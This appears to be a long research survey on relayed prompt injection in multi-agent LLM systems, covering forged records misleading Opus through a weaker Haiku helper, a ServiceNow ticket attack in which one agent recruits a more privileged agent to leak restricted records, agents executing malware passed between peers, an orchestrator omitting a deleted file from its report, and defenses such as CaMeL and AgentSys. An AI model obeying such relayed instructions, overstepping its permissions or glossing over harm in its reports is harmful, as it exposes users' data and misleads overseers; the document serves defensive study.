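| Defense | Comparisons improved | Missed security risks | Final harm | Seconds per task |
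|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 / 25.7 / 23.1 | 17.6 / 16.7 / 20.6 | 153 / 285 / 132 |
| Hiding identity | 20 of 24 | 16.0 / 19.5 / 14.0 | 18.1 / 14.4 / 22.1 | 270 / 287 / 160 |
| Attesting identity | 11 of 24 | 20.6 / 26.6 / 15.1 | 24.1 / 16.9 / 23.4 | 266 / 269 / 139 |
| Verifying before action | 14 of 24 | 13.4 / 32.0 / 15.2 | 17.3 / 17.7 / 21.6 | 341 / 370 / 187 |

Hiding identity helped most consistently because it doesn't depend on what the subagents produce. It takes effect before the orchestrator assigns any work and operates the same way in every harness. The verification rule can help only if useful evidence reaches the orchestrator in time. A safer response was visible in only 20.0% of tasks under OpenClaw, compared with 65.6% under OpenCode and 51.3% under Pi. The rule improved six of the eight measures under both OpenCode and Pi, but only two under OpenClaw.

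In one unprotected OpenClaw run, the orchestrator asked one subagent to inspect a software package and another to install it. A rate limit stopped the inspector's report from arriving, and the installation went ahead. The orchestrator then checked that the files existed, which did not show whether they were safe. The verification defense has a similar weakness, since it enforces a check but cannot ensure that the check addresses the actual danger.

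Attestation rules out false model names, yet final harm rose in all three harnesses, though by only 0.2 points under OpenClaw. Models can still trust a true label too much, as may have happened in the run where Luna sided with Sol. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) makes the same distinction about Agent Cards, the files in which agents advertise their abilities to one another. A cryptographic signature can establish who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. An official-looking credential may even increase the damage. Soffer and colleagues found that models adopted a wrong majority answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, and 19.6% when they were labelled safety-aligned.

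The evidence for hiding identities is weaker when judged by final harm. The average harm score across the three harnesses was 18.3 without a defense and 18.2 with hidden identities, and it rose slightly in two of the three. Three of the 20 improvements were no larger than 0.2 points. Some of the larger ones could have occurred because the judge scored differently when it, too, could no longer see the labels. The researchers did not report how often the protected orchestrators acted on a contradicted response, so the effect of any of these defenses on the 72.0% figure is unknown.

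Earlier work supports the idea that hiding models' identities improves their reasoning. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) compared debates between models with and without identity cues. When the cues were present, models sometimes deferred to a peer after reaching the correct conclusion themselves. They focused more on the arguments when the cues were absent.

Hiding subagents' identities also removes useful information from the orchestrator. Stronger models often give better advice, and agreement between two subagents is weaker evidence if both run on the same model. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) recommends weighting agents by evidence such as their past reliability at the task, rather than by labels of authority. A harness could provide each subagent's track record and indicate which subagents share a model without revealing model names.

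## Injected instructions passed on by another agent

Planted instructions like those in TrustFork can influence an orchestrator that never opens the page containing them. A subagent reads the page, and its report carries the attacker's influence to the orchestrator. This is *relayed injection*, an indirect prompt injection that reaches the main model through another agent's message.

Suppose someone has added text to a software library's migration guide, and Claude Code's web-fetch subagent reads the guide for the main model. The subagent may ignore the added text. If the text is an instruction, the subagent may obey it with its own tools. It may also repeat the text in its answer, so the main model reads a false statement about the library from a helper it consulted.

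A helper that gives a good answer may also have obeyed an injected instruction. Mao and colleagues report that in the TrustFork run where two subagents followed the same planted instruction to delete a file, the orchestrator kept both of their reports. Its final answer summarized the page confidently without mentioning the missing file.

### What a summary removes and what it adds

The original page shows whether a sentence comes from the official guide or a visitor's comment, and who wrote it and when. A short summary usually drops these details. It also makes the helper appear to be the author, because the main model receives the text from its own helper in answer to its own question.

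*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as a version of the *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. In the paper's experiments, subagents read hostile content and passed on the attacker's request as if it were an ordinary status report. A malicious web page caused three open-source agent frameworks to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models. Older injection attacks, which addressed a single agent, almost never did so in the same systems. The averages do not separate strong helpers from weak ones.

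Warnings can also get lost between agents. In one of these runs, a coding agent refused to write harmful code. A file-reading agent then wrote some as an example, with a comment not to execute it, and a third agent executed it.

Context can also be lost when an agent delegates work to a helper. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, found that orchestrators that delegate one small step at a time hide the overall purpose from their subagents. In one example, the orchestrator identified the task as malicious, but the subagent received only its own step and completed it. Most of their tests used harmful requests from users, so the findings apply only indirectly to relayed injection.

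Checks made after the harness stores a summary may come too late. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that filtering stored memories by source fails after an ordinary summarizing step, because the summary no longer records how much authority each source had. An agent can also cause this problem by summarizing its own session. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) showed that such summaries turned outside text into apparent user instructions in five open-source coding agents.

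According to Anthropic, the classifier in Claude Code can block a task when the main model delegates it but can only add a warning to the report that comes back. The main model then has to decide what to do with a report it cannot compare with the source.

### A weaker reader for a stronger model

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, a November 2026 workshop paper by Wang and Mannby, provides the most direct evidence on a weaker model steering a stronger one. They gave coding agents a folder of records about fictional events and asked 180 questions, each with two possible answers. One genuine record contained the right answer, and the researchers left it in place but added forged records that supported the wrong one.

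Each forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could notice. It was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

In Claude Code, the main model was Opus 5 and the helper was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. The table shows how many of the 180 answers changed from right to wrong because of the forgery.

| Product and forgery | Main model reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Main model relies on the weaker helper | Main model relies on an equal helper |
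|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five false documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The errors came from putting a less careful helper between the main model and the evidence, not from delegation itself. When the helper was a second copy of the main model, almost none of the answers changed. When the folder contained no forgeries, delegation produced no errors in either product.

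The paper's title slightly overstates these results. With five false documents, Haiku alone got 136 answers wrong, but the system with Opus in charge got 75 wrong. Opus may have rejected some of Haiku's mistakes. Haiku's task also differed, because it chose between two named answers when working alone but wrote a summary as a helper.

Forgeries could mislead the main models too. Wang and Mannby count only two errors in 1,080 trials where the main model read the files itself, but this total excludes the forgeries that worked on it. When they removed both flaws from one type of forgery, Opus got 175 of 180 answers wrong on its own and 173 with a helper. With the flaws present, it misled Opus 31 times alone and 128 times through Haiku. A strong main model therefore offers protection only when the source contains a visible sign of trouble and that sign reaches the main model.

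### What Haiku left out

Because Haiku's reports were visible in Claude Code, the researchers could measure what the summaries left out. When Opus read the five false documents itself, it pointed out the missing origin details in all 180 runs. Haiku mentioned the problem in its reports in only 96.

Opus reached the wrong answer with 54 of the 84 reports that omitted this warning sign (64%) and 21 of the 96 that kept it (22%). Omission thus seems to explain much of the harm, but Opus still did far worse with a report that kept the warning sign than with the document itself.

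This comparison is not a controlled test, because nobody randomly assigned which reports would keep the warning. Haiku may have dropped it more often in cases that were harder for other reasons. With the single false annotation, Haiku's reports kept the warning in only 55 cases, and chance could explain the difference between the error rates with it (7%) and without it (13%).

Wang and Mannby also tested whether the delivery route affects how often models adopt a false report. They delivered the same report either as the result of a subagent call or as a message from a peer. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it came from a subagent and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came from a peer, though the peer group is small. Gong and colleagues found no significant change when they relabeled a message's source, but the two results are compatible if models respond more to the technical channel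 than to a description of the sender.

In a separate simulation, five strong models each had to give a final answer based on a worker's report, without access to the original record. When the worker had been fooled, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. When given the original record, the same models made no errors in 780 trials.

### How closely the test matches real use

Wang and Mannby describe both products as unmodified, but they required the main models to delegate. In Claude Code, they removed Opus's file tools, so it could ask Haiku another question but could not open a suspicious file itself. In Codex, they told the main model to delegate. Opus used tools in 3.2 turns on average when it delegated and 6.3 when it read the files itself. The researchers suggest that delegation reduces the opportunities to check, though part of this gap comes from their removal of the file tools.

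The main model normally has those file tools. With them and an instruction to check the record itself, it made no errors in 40 trials. The attack also failed in a code repository, where one search was enough to check a claim.

The cheaper subagent is described as each product's default, but Claude Code's Explore subagent usually runs on the same model as the main conversation. The pairing of Opus and Haiku is closer to the web-fetch setup.

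Two simple instructions helped. Without them, the system gave the wrong answer in 15 of 40 trials. Requiring the subagent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and telling it that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. Neither result shows how often these instructions would lead a system to reject genuine records.

### Planted commands on the live web

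The forgeries that worked in this study were false records. A planted file that openly gave instructions to AI readers failed in every system where Wang and Mannby tried it. A main model in 2026 may therefore be better protected against commands passed on by another agent than against false information.

Open commands occur on real websites, but rarely. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. An agent that fetched 1,000 pages at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. The chance can be much higher if an attacker knows which pages the agent will read and plants instructions there.

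Some of these instructions have purposes other than attacking users. Thousands are meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content or to reveal that a visitor is a bot, and about 1,500 are meant to promote or damage a reputation. The researchers found the instructions by searching for typical command phrases, so their count would leave out a page that contained a false statement but no such phrase.

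Thirteen models were then asked to summarize pages with planted instructions. The smaller models obeyed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Letting a helper like web-fetch see where on the page each piece of text came from may therefore be an easy precaution.

### The same request by three routes

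*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware on a test machine when the instruction came in a direct request, a poisoned document or a message from another agent. The models date from November 2024 to July 2025 and include GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open-weight models, so the results describe systems that are now well over a year old.

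In the direct version, the harmful request came from the user. In the document version, a user asked an ordinary question and the agent retrieved a document with the harmful request hidden inside. In the peer version, one agent read the poisoned document and called a second agent, which had access to a terminal. The researchers prepared six variants of the harmful prompt and tried each up to three times per model and version.

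The table's first results column gives the paper's headline figures. The second shows how many of the 108 model-prompt combinations succeeded, according to the paper's detailed results.

| Route | Models that complied at least once | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

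The headline figures exaggerate how reliably the attacks worked, because a model counted as vulnerable if just one of as many as 18 attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of complying with each attempt would have an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 attempts. The peer route was still the most successful by either measure.

The advantage of sending prompts through a peer agent rather than directly came from six of the 18 models, which complied with more of the six prompts when a peer sent them. Five models complied with fewer, and seven complied with the same number. Claude Opus 4 complied with two prompts from a user and five from a peer, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from one to four. Llama 4 resisted every prompt sent directly or placed in a document but complied with four from a peer.

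### Whether the cause was trust in a peer

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust users or documents. They argue that only trust in the other agent could explain the difference, because the agents had the same internal structure in all three versions, but other things also changed between versions.

The direct and document versions surrounded the harmful command with urgent, manipulative language, which a safety-trained model might recognize as suspicious. In the peer version, the second agent received only the command, and it may have complied because nothing in the message looked like an attack.

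The second agent also had a different role. Its instructions said that other agents would call on it for specific operations, which it was to carry out. A model with those instructions might obey a bare command from a user just as readily. The researchers did not test this, so the experiment cannot separate trust in a peer from the effects of wording and role.

A follow-up with three of the models suggests that the success of the peer route depends on the agents' tools, not just on trust in the peer. When the agents had only a simple network-testing tool, the attack succeeded through the direct and document routes but failed through the peer on all three models. The second agent picked out the legitimate part of the request and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the peer route worked again on all three.

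The study also provides little evidence about weak helpers and strong main models. It does not name the model behind the calling agent, so the relative strength of the two agents is unknown. The message was an order to an agent whose role was to follow orders, whereas a main model usually receives a report and decides what to do next. The results are therefore best read as evidence about agents passing commands to each other.

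### A ticket in ServiceNow

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published a case from a commercial product. ServiceNow sells software that organizations use to manage support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist platform lets AI agents handle some of that work. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, showed that an agent with few abilities could bring in another with more. His test went as follows:

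1. Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. As that user, he opened a ticket with planted instructions in its description.
2. An administrator used an agent that reads tickets and summarizes them for categorization. The agent read the planted instructions.
3. The platform found a second agent, one that could read and change records, to do what the first could not.
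4. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ticket that the low-privileged user owned. That user could now read them.

ServiceNow's access rules had blocked the user from opening the restricted ticket, but the agents could open it because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. The platform's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email the contents of records.

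Three default settings connected the two agents. The platform's standard language models support *agent discovery*, which lets one agent find another to help with a task. The platform automatically groups agents deployed to the same channel into one team. It also makes each published agent discoverable by the others. AppOmni says many administrators do not realize these connections exist.

Costello notes that, even with the defaults in place, the attack works only if the relevant tools can run without a person's approval. If the second agent had needed permission to copy the restricted text, the administrator could have stopped it, but only by noticing that the action had nothing to do with categorizing a ticket.

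ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behavior was intended. According to The Hacker News, the company then updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Its position is understandable, since the agents' ability to find each other is a feature and customers can change the settings. But administrators who do not know that their agents form a team have no reason to separate them. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow did patch another flaw in its agent software, which AppOmni had also found, and that the company had no evidence of earlier exploitation.

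AppOmni has a commercial interest in the subject, and the same article promotes AgentGuard, its product for monitoring AI agents, as a way to detect these attacks. The article's other recommendations require no purchase. It advises requiring approval for powerful tools, not enabling a setting that overrides such approval, and putting agents with different duties in separate teams. The demonstration is also specific enough that ServiceNow could confirm the behavior. MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk research, not an incident, and Costello describes only his own tests.

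The second agent was more powerful because of its tools and permissions. AppOmni does not report that this agent ran on a more capable model, and both agents may well have used the same one, because customers choose a default model for their conversational agents. The case shows that an agent with little authority can redirect one with more, but it is not evidence that a weaker model can manipulate a stronger one.

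### Fourteen routes through six agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, September 2026) tested defenses for this kind of system. The study used six agents that analyze financial documents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy tried 50 attacks on each of 14 routes, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

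The researchers ran the system on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate for each route. The figures are therefore worst cases for old models. The researchers varied the model behind the system but did not pair a weak helper with a strong orchestrator, so the figures describe attacks between agents of similar capability.

Before the new defenses, the agents had only instructions to reject unauthorized requests, and attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time. The researchers then added four measures:

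- **Signed messages.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it.
- **Filters between agents.** Software checks the format and length of each message, and a classifier looks for instructions in what should be data.
- **Restricted tools.** Each agent can use only the tools that its role requires.
- **Traffic monitoring.** A separate monitor looks for unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and messages out of order.

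The table shows attack success rates by entry point into the system. In attacks on coordination, the attacker tries to make the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent, accept a corrupted result or keep a compromised task running.

| Defense | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
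| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single measure worked well in every category. Filters reduced attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5%, while signing had no effect on them. The paper gives an overall rate of 4.2% with all four measures, but its figures for the four categories average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes. Either figure is a large improvement on 31.2%.

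### What a signature can prove

Signing has a large effect on messages between agents, but a signed message, like a signed Agent Card, can still be false. In a relayed injection, the real retrieval agent reads a poisoned document and writes the report itself, so the system would sign that report like any other.

In Paul and Nandy's most successful attack route between agents, one agent's reply manipulated the agent that received it. This worked 36% of the time before the defenses. Signing cut the average across the four message routes to 2.8%, so this route could have succeeded at most about 11% of the time, even if the other three had fallen to zero. The researchers explain that planted instructions cannot forge a valid signature, but this explanation does not cover a genuine agent signing a bad report. The record of contributors might help if it led the receiving agent to distrust reports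 based on outside documents, but the researchers do not describe such a rule.

Paul and Nandy placed filters at every boundary between agents to detect instructions. The filters cut attacks through tool results by more than three-quarters, but, puzzlingly, the success rate of attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%.

Paul and Nandy used the same 50 attacks per route before and after adding the defenses. They had refined the attacks to get past the agents' instructions, but not past the filters or the monitor. A real attacker could adapt to both, and they acknowledge that success rates might then be higher. They report a 2.3% false alarm rate for the classifier and a 4.7% increase in running time, but not how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed.

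Restricting tools depends less on recognizing an attack than any other measure, because an agent cannot use a tool it does not have. Paul and Nandy found that restricting tools stopped every attempt to use tools outside an agent's role. It might not have helped in the ServiceNow case, where the second agent used tools from its own role for an unauthorized purpose. Preventing that would also require limits on which agents can call each other, as in designs that isolate agents from untrusted text.

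### Weak points in recorded runs

The studies so far created their attacks. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, an August 2026 study, began with recordings of agents doing ordinary benchmark tasks. People had already labeled 836 errors in the 147 recordings. The researchers looked for errors that an attacker could deliberately cause and that spread beyond the step where they began. They assigned 452 errors, in 108 recordings, to four classes of weak point:

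| Weak point | Errors | Recordings affected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not keep outside content separate from instructions | 154 | 102 |
| The orchestrator accepts one result without a cross-check | 110 | 78 |
| The agent stops before it has finished its plan | 57 | 56 |
| The agent retries a step without checking who responds | 131 | 77 |

None of these is a successful attack, because nobody attacked the recorded systems. The first class is especially easy to mistake for one because the paper calls it prompt injection. In its main example, an agent claimed to have found something through its search agent, but it had invented this source, since the recording contains no call to a search agent. An orchestrator that accepted this claim might also accept a planted one, but the recording doesn't show that it would.

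One of the two benchmarks used a single coding agent, and the paper's percentages imply that 31 of the 147 recordings came from it. The fourth weak point, where an impostor could take another agent's place, appeared in 83.9% of those recordings and 44.0% of the others, so it was more common where there was no other agent to replace. The researchers observed agents repeating a failed tool call without checking the response, which is a real weakness but a different one from impersonation.

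### Whether the model or the pipeline matters more

Bappy and colleagues then ran attacks on a separate pipeline of ten agents. They tested GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn, using the same model for every agent. Between 61% and 86% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the weak point targeted. An attack that planted content counted as successful if the content passed through at least two agents without a warning, even if the final answer was correct. The pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks, although it included a reviewer, a critic and a validator.

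The researchers conclude that security depends on the pipeline's structure rather than the model, because attack success rates varied more between types of attack than between models. They support this with a formula for the probability that an attack succeeds, which contains no term for the model. But the formula defines success as the failure of a check that the pipeline lacks, so it assumes the conclusion.

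Wang and Mannby's results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of this claim. They kept Claude Code and the five false documents the same and changed only the helper's model. Opus gave 75 wrong answers out of 180 when the helper was Haiku, and none when it was a second copy of Opus. Bappy and colleagues could not have observed this effect, because every agent in their pipeline was as capable as the agent whose report it read.

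## System designs that limit what a helper's message can do

In Wang and Mannby's test, replacing Haiku with a second copy of Opus removed the errors but also the savings from using a cheap helper. A developer can instead keep the helper and restrict what its messages can do. The vigilance harness, hidden identities and filters between agents are mostly meant to improve how a pipeline judges a message. Other designs are meant to limit the damage even when every model misjudges a message.

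### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an early design of this kind. The main model, which Willison calls privileged, takes the user's requests and has access to tools. The helper, which he calls quarantined, reads untrusted text such as email and has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes material between them. Willison assumes that the helper could "go rogue at any moment", so its free text must never reach the main model.

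Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller gives the request to the main model.
2. The main model asks for the latest email under the name $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores it, but the main model sees only the name.
3. The main model asks the helper to summarize $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and passes it to the helper.
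4. The controller stores the helper's summary as $VAR2 and tells the main model that the summary is ready.
5. The main model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

If the email contains a planted instruction to delete the user's messages, the helper can't follow it because it has no tool for deleting them, and the main model never reads the instruction. The user may still get a summary that is false or designed to persuade them to give away private data.

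Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the main model.

The pattern also suits some tasks much better than others. In the library update, the main model could instruct a helper to list the renamed functions in the migration guide, then have software apply the list without showing it to the main model. But if the guide also calls for a new configuration file, that requirement would not reach the main model, so it could not add the step.

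### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern stops an attacker from choosing the main model's actions, but not from changing the data those actions use. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and Willison (2025) accepts the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the helper has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the helper may return the attacker's address, and the main model will send the document there.

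Their system, CaMeL, keeps the separation between the two models and adds a check on where data can go. Willison explains it with a simpler request, to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The main model writes a short program from the user's request alone, in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the email, asks the helper for the address and sends the reminder.
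2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out each step. The helper reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
4. Before each action, the interpreter applies a rule. It always allows fetching the email, but it allows sending only to a recipient that the user's policies trust. For an unknown address, it can ask the user to approve the message.

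An attacker can still make the helper return the wrong address, but cannot erase the record that the address came from an email. The system can block the message even if neither model notices anything suspicious.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using a smaller model as CaMeL's helper, since extracting data is easier than planning. If the helper runs on the user's computer, the main model's vendor never sees the contents of the email.

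The main drawback is the burden on whoever writes the rules. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain security policies, and that frequent approval requests wear people down until they approve everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that he could write good policies himself.

Rules about origin and destination also do not check whether a value is true. If the helper misreports the meeting time and Bob is a trusted recipient, the reminder may go out with the wrong time. A stricter rule could require approval for any text that came from an email, but the user would then have to approve most of what the assistant writes. The library update has the same problem, because nearly every edit depends on what the agent read in the migration guide.

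### AgentSys

CaMeL's main model plans without seeing the data. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, February 2026) instead lets the main model see selected results and change its plan as it goes.

The researchers wanted to keep raw tool results out of the main model's context because planted instructions do more harm the longer they stay there. On tasks with four tool calls and no defense, instructions planted in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the second and 5.9% for the third. They attribute this to the model rereading the instruction at every later step.

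AgentSys handles each tool call separately:

1. Before it sees the result, the main model declares which fields it wants back and their types, such as a name and an email address, both as text.
2. A new helper receives the raw result, the list of fields and a short record of earlier tool calls. It does not receive the user's request or the main model's history.
3. The helper fills in the fields. It can call further tools, whose results go to further isolated helpers. If one of those calls could change something outside the system, another model, the validator, first checks whether it fits the user's request. The validator doesn't see the raw tool results.
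4. If the validator refuses, a further model call deletes anything in the result that looks like an instruction, and the helper starts again. After a fixed number of attempts, the helper returns an error.
5. The main model receives the completed fields and never sees the raw result.

Wen and colleagues describe the returned values as "schema-validated", but the software only checks that the reply is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. The declared fields guide the helper, but the software does not enforce them. The researchers acknowledge that a text field can still carry a planted instruction.

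The AgentSys paper reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. This table gives its results with GPT-4o mini, including those from its own run of CaMeL. The dual-model pattern is missing because Willison proposed it without testing it.

| System | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens used |
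|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% | – |
| AgentSys, complete | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% | 6.09 million |

Isolation accounts for most of the protection. Without it, but with the other checks in place, attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time. Cleaning every tool result, whether or not the validator had flagged a problem, cut the attack success rate to 0.2%. But it also reduced ordinary task completion to 50.9%, because it removed information that the tasks needed.

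The complete system finished more ordinary tasks than isolation alone, which is harder to explain. The validator and the cleaning step only intervene when a helper tries to change something, so they should contribute little when there is no attack. Perhaps they stopped helpers from making unnecessary changes. The complete system outperformed no defense by the equivalent of about one task in 97, so the safest conclusion is that AgentSys did not reduce performance on this benchmark.

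The comparison is probably unfair to CaMeL. Wen and colleagues blame its low completion rate on rigid execution, but CaMeL also requires the main model to write a correct program before it has seen any data, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, is poorly suited to this. Debenedetti and colleagues, however, wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". A current frontier model would probably complete far more than 30% of the tasks. The absence of successful attacks is more likely to carry over to a stronger model because it comes largely from CaMeL's rules, although a system that fails most of its tasks also gives attackers fewer opportunities.

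AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended system, and CaMeL about seven times as many. If a helper model priced at a tenth of the main model handled all of AgentSys's extra tokens, the total bill would rise by only about 30%.

Wen and colleagues also tried attacks designed specifically for AgentSys. A handwritten one succeeded 1.4% of the time. One that another model refined automatically succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% on the banking tasks. The researchers describe the 2.1% as a reduction of more than 93% from the undefended rate of 30.7%, but that rate comes from the benchmark's standard attack, not the refined one. On a second benchmark, ASB, the standard attack succeeded 4.25% of the time.

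These rates all count attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, so they don't measure how often false data led the main model to a bad decision. AgentSys does little to prevent such decisions. Its validator checks the actions that helpers attempt but not the main model's own actions, so the main model can act on a false value unchecked. CaMeL checks the final action, so it can at least catch a value from an untrusted source.

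### A helper with three possible replies

Text fields are the weakest part of AgentSys, and some questions can be answered without them. Willison allowed one exception to his rule that the helper's output must never reach the main model. If the helper only has to sort text into fixed categories, software can check that the reply is one of them and then pass it to the main model.

Suppose a helper reads about a software library and may return only "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". The harness treats any other reply as "unsure". The main model installs the library if the reply is "safe", rejects it if "unsafe" and asks the user if "unsure". An attacker with complete control of the helper can choose among these outcomes, but cannot use it to ask the main model to delete a file or send an email, because no permitted reply has that meaning.

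A helper limited to fixed answers can still give a wrong one. If five of 100 libraries are unsafe, a compromised helper that always answers "safe" will get all five installed, and one that always answers "unsafe" will block 95 good ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a similar case. A spam filter that may answer only "YES" or "NO" reads a comment in which the spammer assures language models that it is not spam. If this leads the filter to answer "NO", the spammer has controlled the result even though the answer is a permitted one.

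In Wang and Mannby's test, the five forged documents misled Haiku in most cases when it worked alone, even though it had only two answers to choose from.

Restricting the reply doesn't remove a bias either. Suppose the reviewer with a bias of 0.12 may report only that an update needs a "low", "medium" or "high" amount of testing, and the main model responds by spending one-sixth, one-half or five-sixths of the budget. The reviewer picks the word that brings spending closest to its own target, so it reports "high" whenever an update needs more than about 55% of the budget. As a result, the main model overspends by an average of 8 percentage points. Its loss is 0.0189, compared with 0.0144 if it had followed the reviewer's exact figures, because the three words add imprecision to the bias.

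The restriction does help if the reviewer is hostile. A hostile reviewer that could name any figure might always demand the whole budget, for an average loss of 0.333. If it is limited to three words, it can demand at most five-sixths of the budget, and the average loss falls to 0.194. In this example, the developer accepts a slightly worse result from a mildly biased reviewer to limit what a hostile one can do.

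### When the main model needs detail

A reply of "unsafe" does not identify the problem or the fix. For example, if the new version of the library shortens the default timeout from 30 seconds to 5, the project's slower requests will fail. To fix this, the main model needs the name of the changed setting and its new value.

The main model could ask the helper more questions with restricted replies. Five questions with three possible replies each can distinguish up to 243 situations, which is plenty, but someone has to think of the right questions. If none is about timeouts, the main model will not learn about the timeout change. Web-fetch has the same weakness.

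The developer could instead let the helper return only a number of seconds between 1 and 600. The harness can then reject a sentence, a negative number or a figure in the thousands. But if the correct timeout is 5 seconds, the harness will still accept 500, because it checks only that the value is a number in the allowed range. A narrower range reduces the possible error. With a maximum of 60, the helper can overstate the new timeout by at most 55 seconds.

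Checking the helper's values against a list from a trusted source gives stronger protection. For example, when the helper reports renamed functions, the harness can reject any old name that doesn't appear in the project's code. The helper could still choose the wrong function, but it could not put a sentence of instructions in that field. This check doesn't work for the new names, because the project has never used them, but the harness could look those up in the new version of the library.

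Some answers, such as an explanation of why a migration failed or a warning that two settings conflict in rare cases, do not fit any such format. The main model must then either accept free text from the helper or read the original page, and both let untrusted text back into its context. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) examines such design choices in ten case studies, ranging from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents. Its designs are meant to provide meaningful protection without restricting the agent too much.

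### Published rules on the authority of other agents' messages

When a helper sends free text, the main model's training affects how it treats any instructions in that text. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how models should treat such instructions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says Claude should give weight to instructions from its *principals*, which are Anthropic, the companies that build products on its models, and users. When Claude is an orchestrator, the subagents that report to it are not its principals, so it should treat any instructions in their output "as information rather than as commands", as it would instructions in a search result or a document. Claude also does not have to follow instructions from outside agents, such as one that represents the other side in a negotiation, and it can treat clearly adversarial agents with suspicion.

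A Claude orchestrator does have authority over its subagents. It acts as their operator or user, so they should give weight to its instructions. If a false report from one subagent misleads the orchestrator, the orchestrator's mistaken instructions will reach the other subagents with the authority of a principal.

Anthropic gives less guidance on whether to believe what a subagent reports. It asks Claude to use good judgment, which could mean trusting a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and being skeptical of unreliable websites. A small model's summary of a website falls somewhere between these two examples. Anthropic says it will probably provide more detailed guidance on systems with several models.

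The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, developers and users, and then default guidelines. Tool messages, the model's own earlier messages and quoted or untrusted text have no authority. A helper's report usually reaches the main model as a tool result, so by default the main model should not obey instructions in it.

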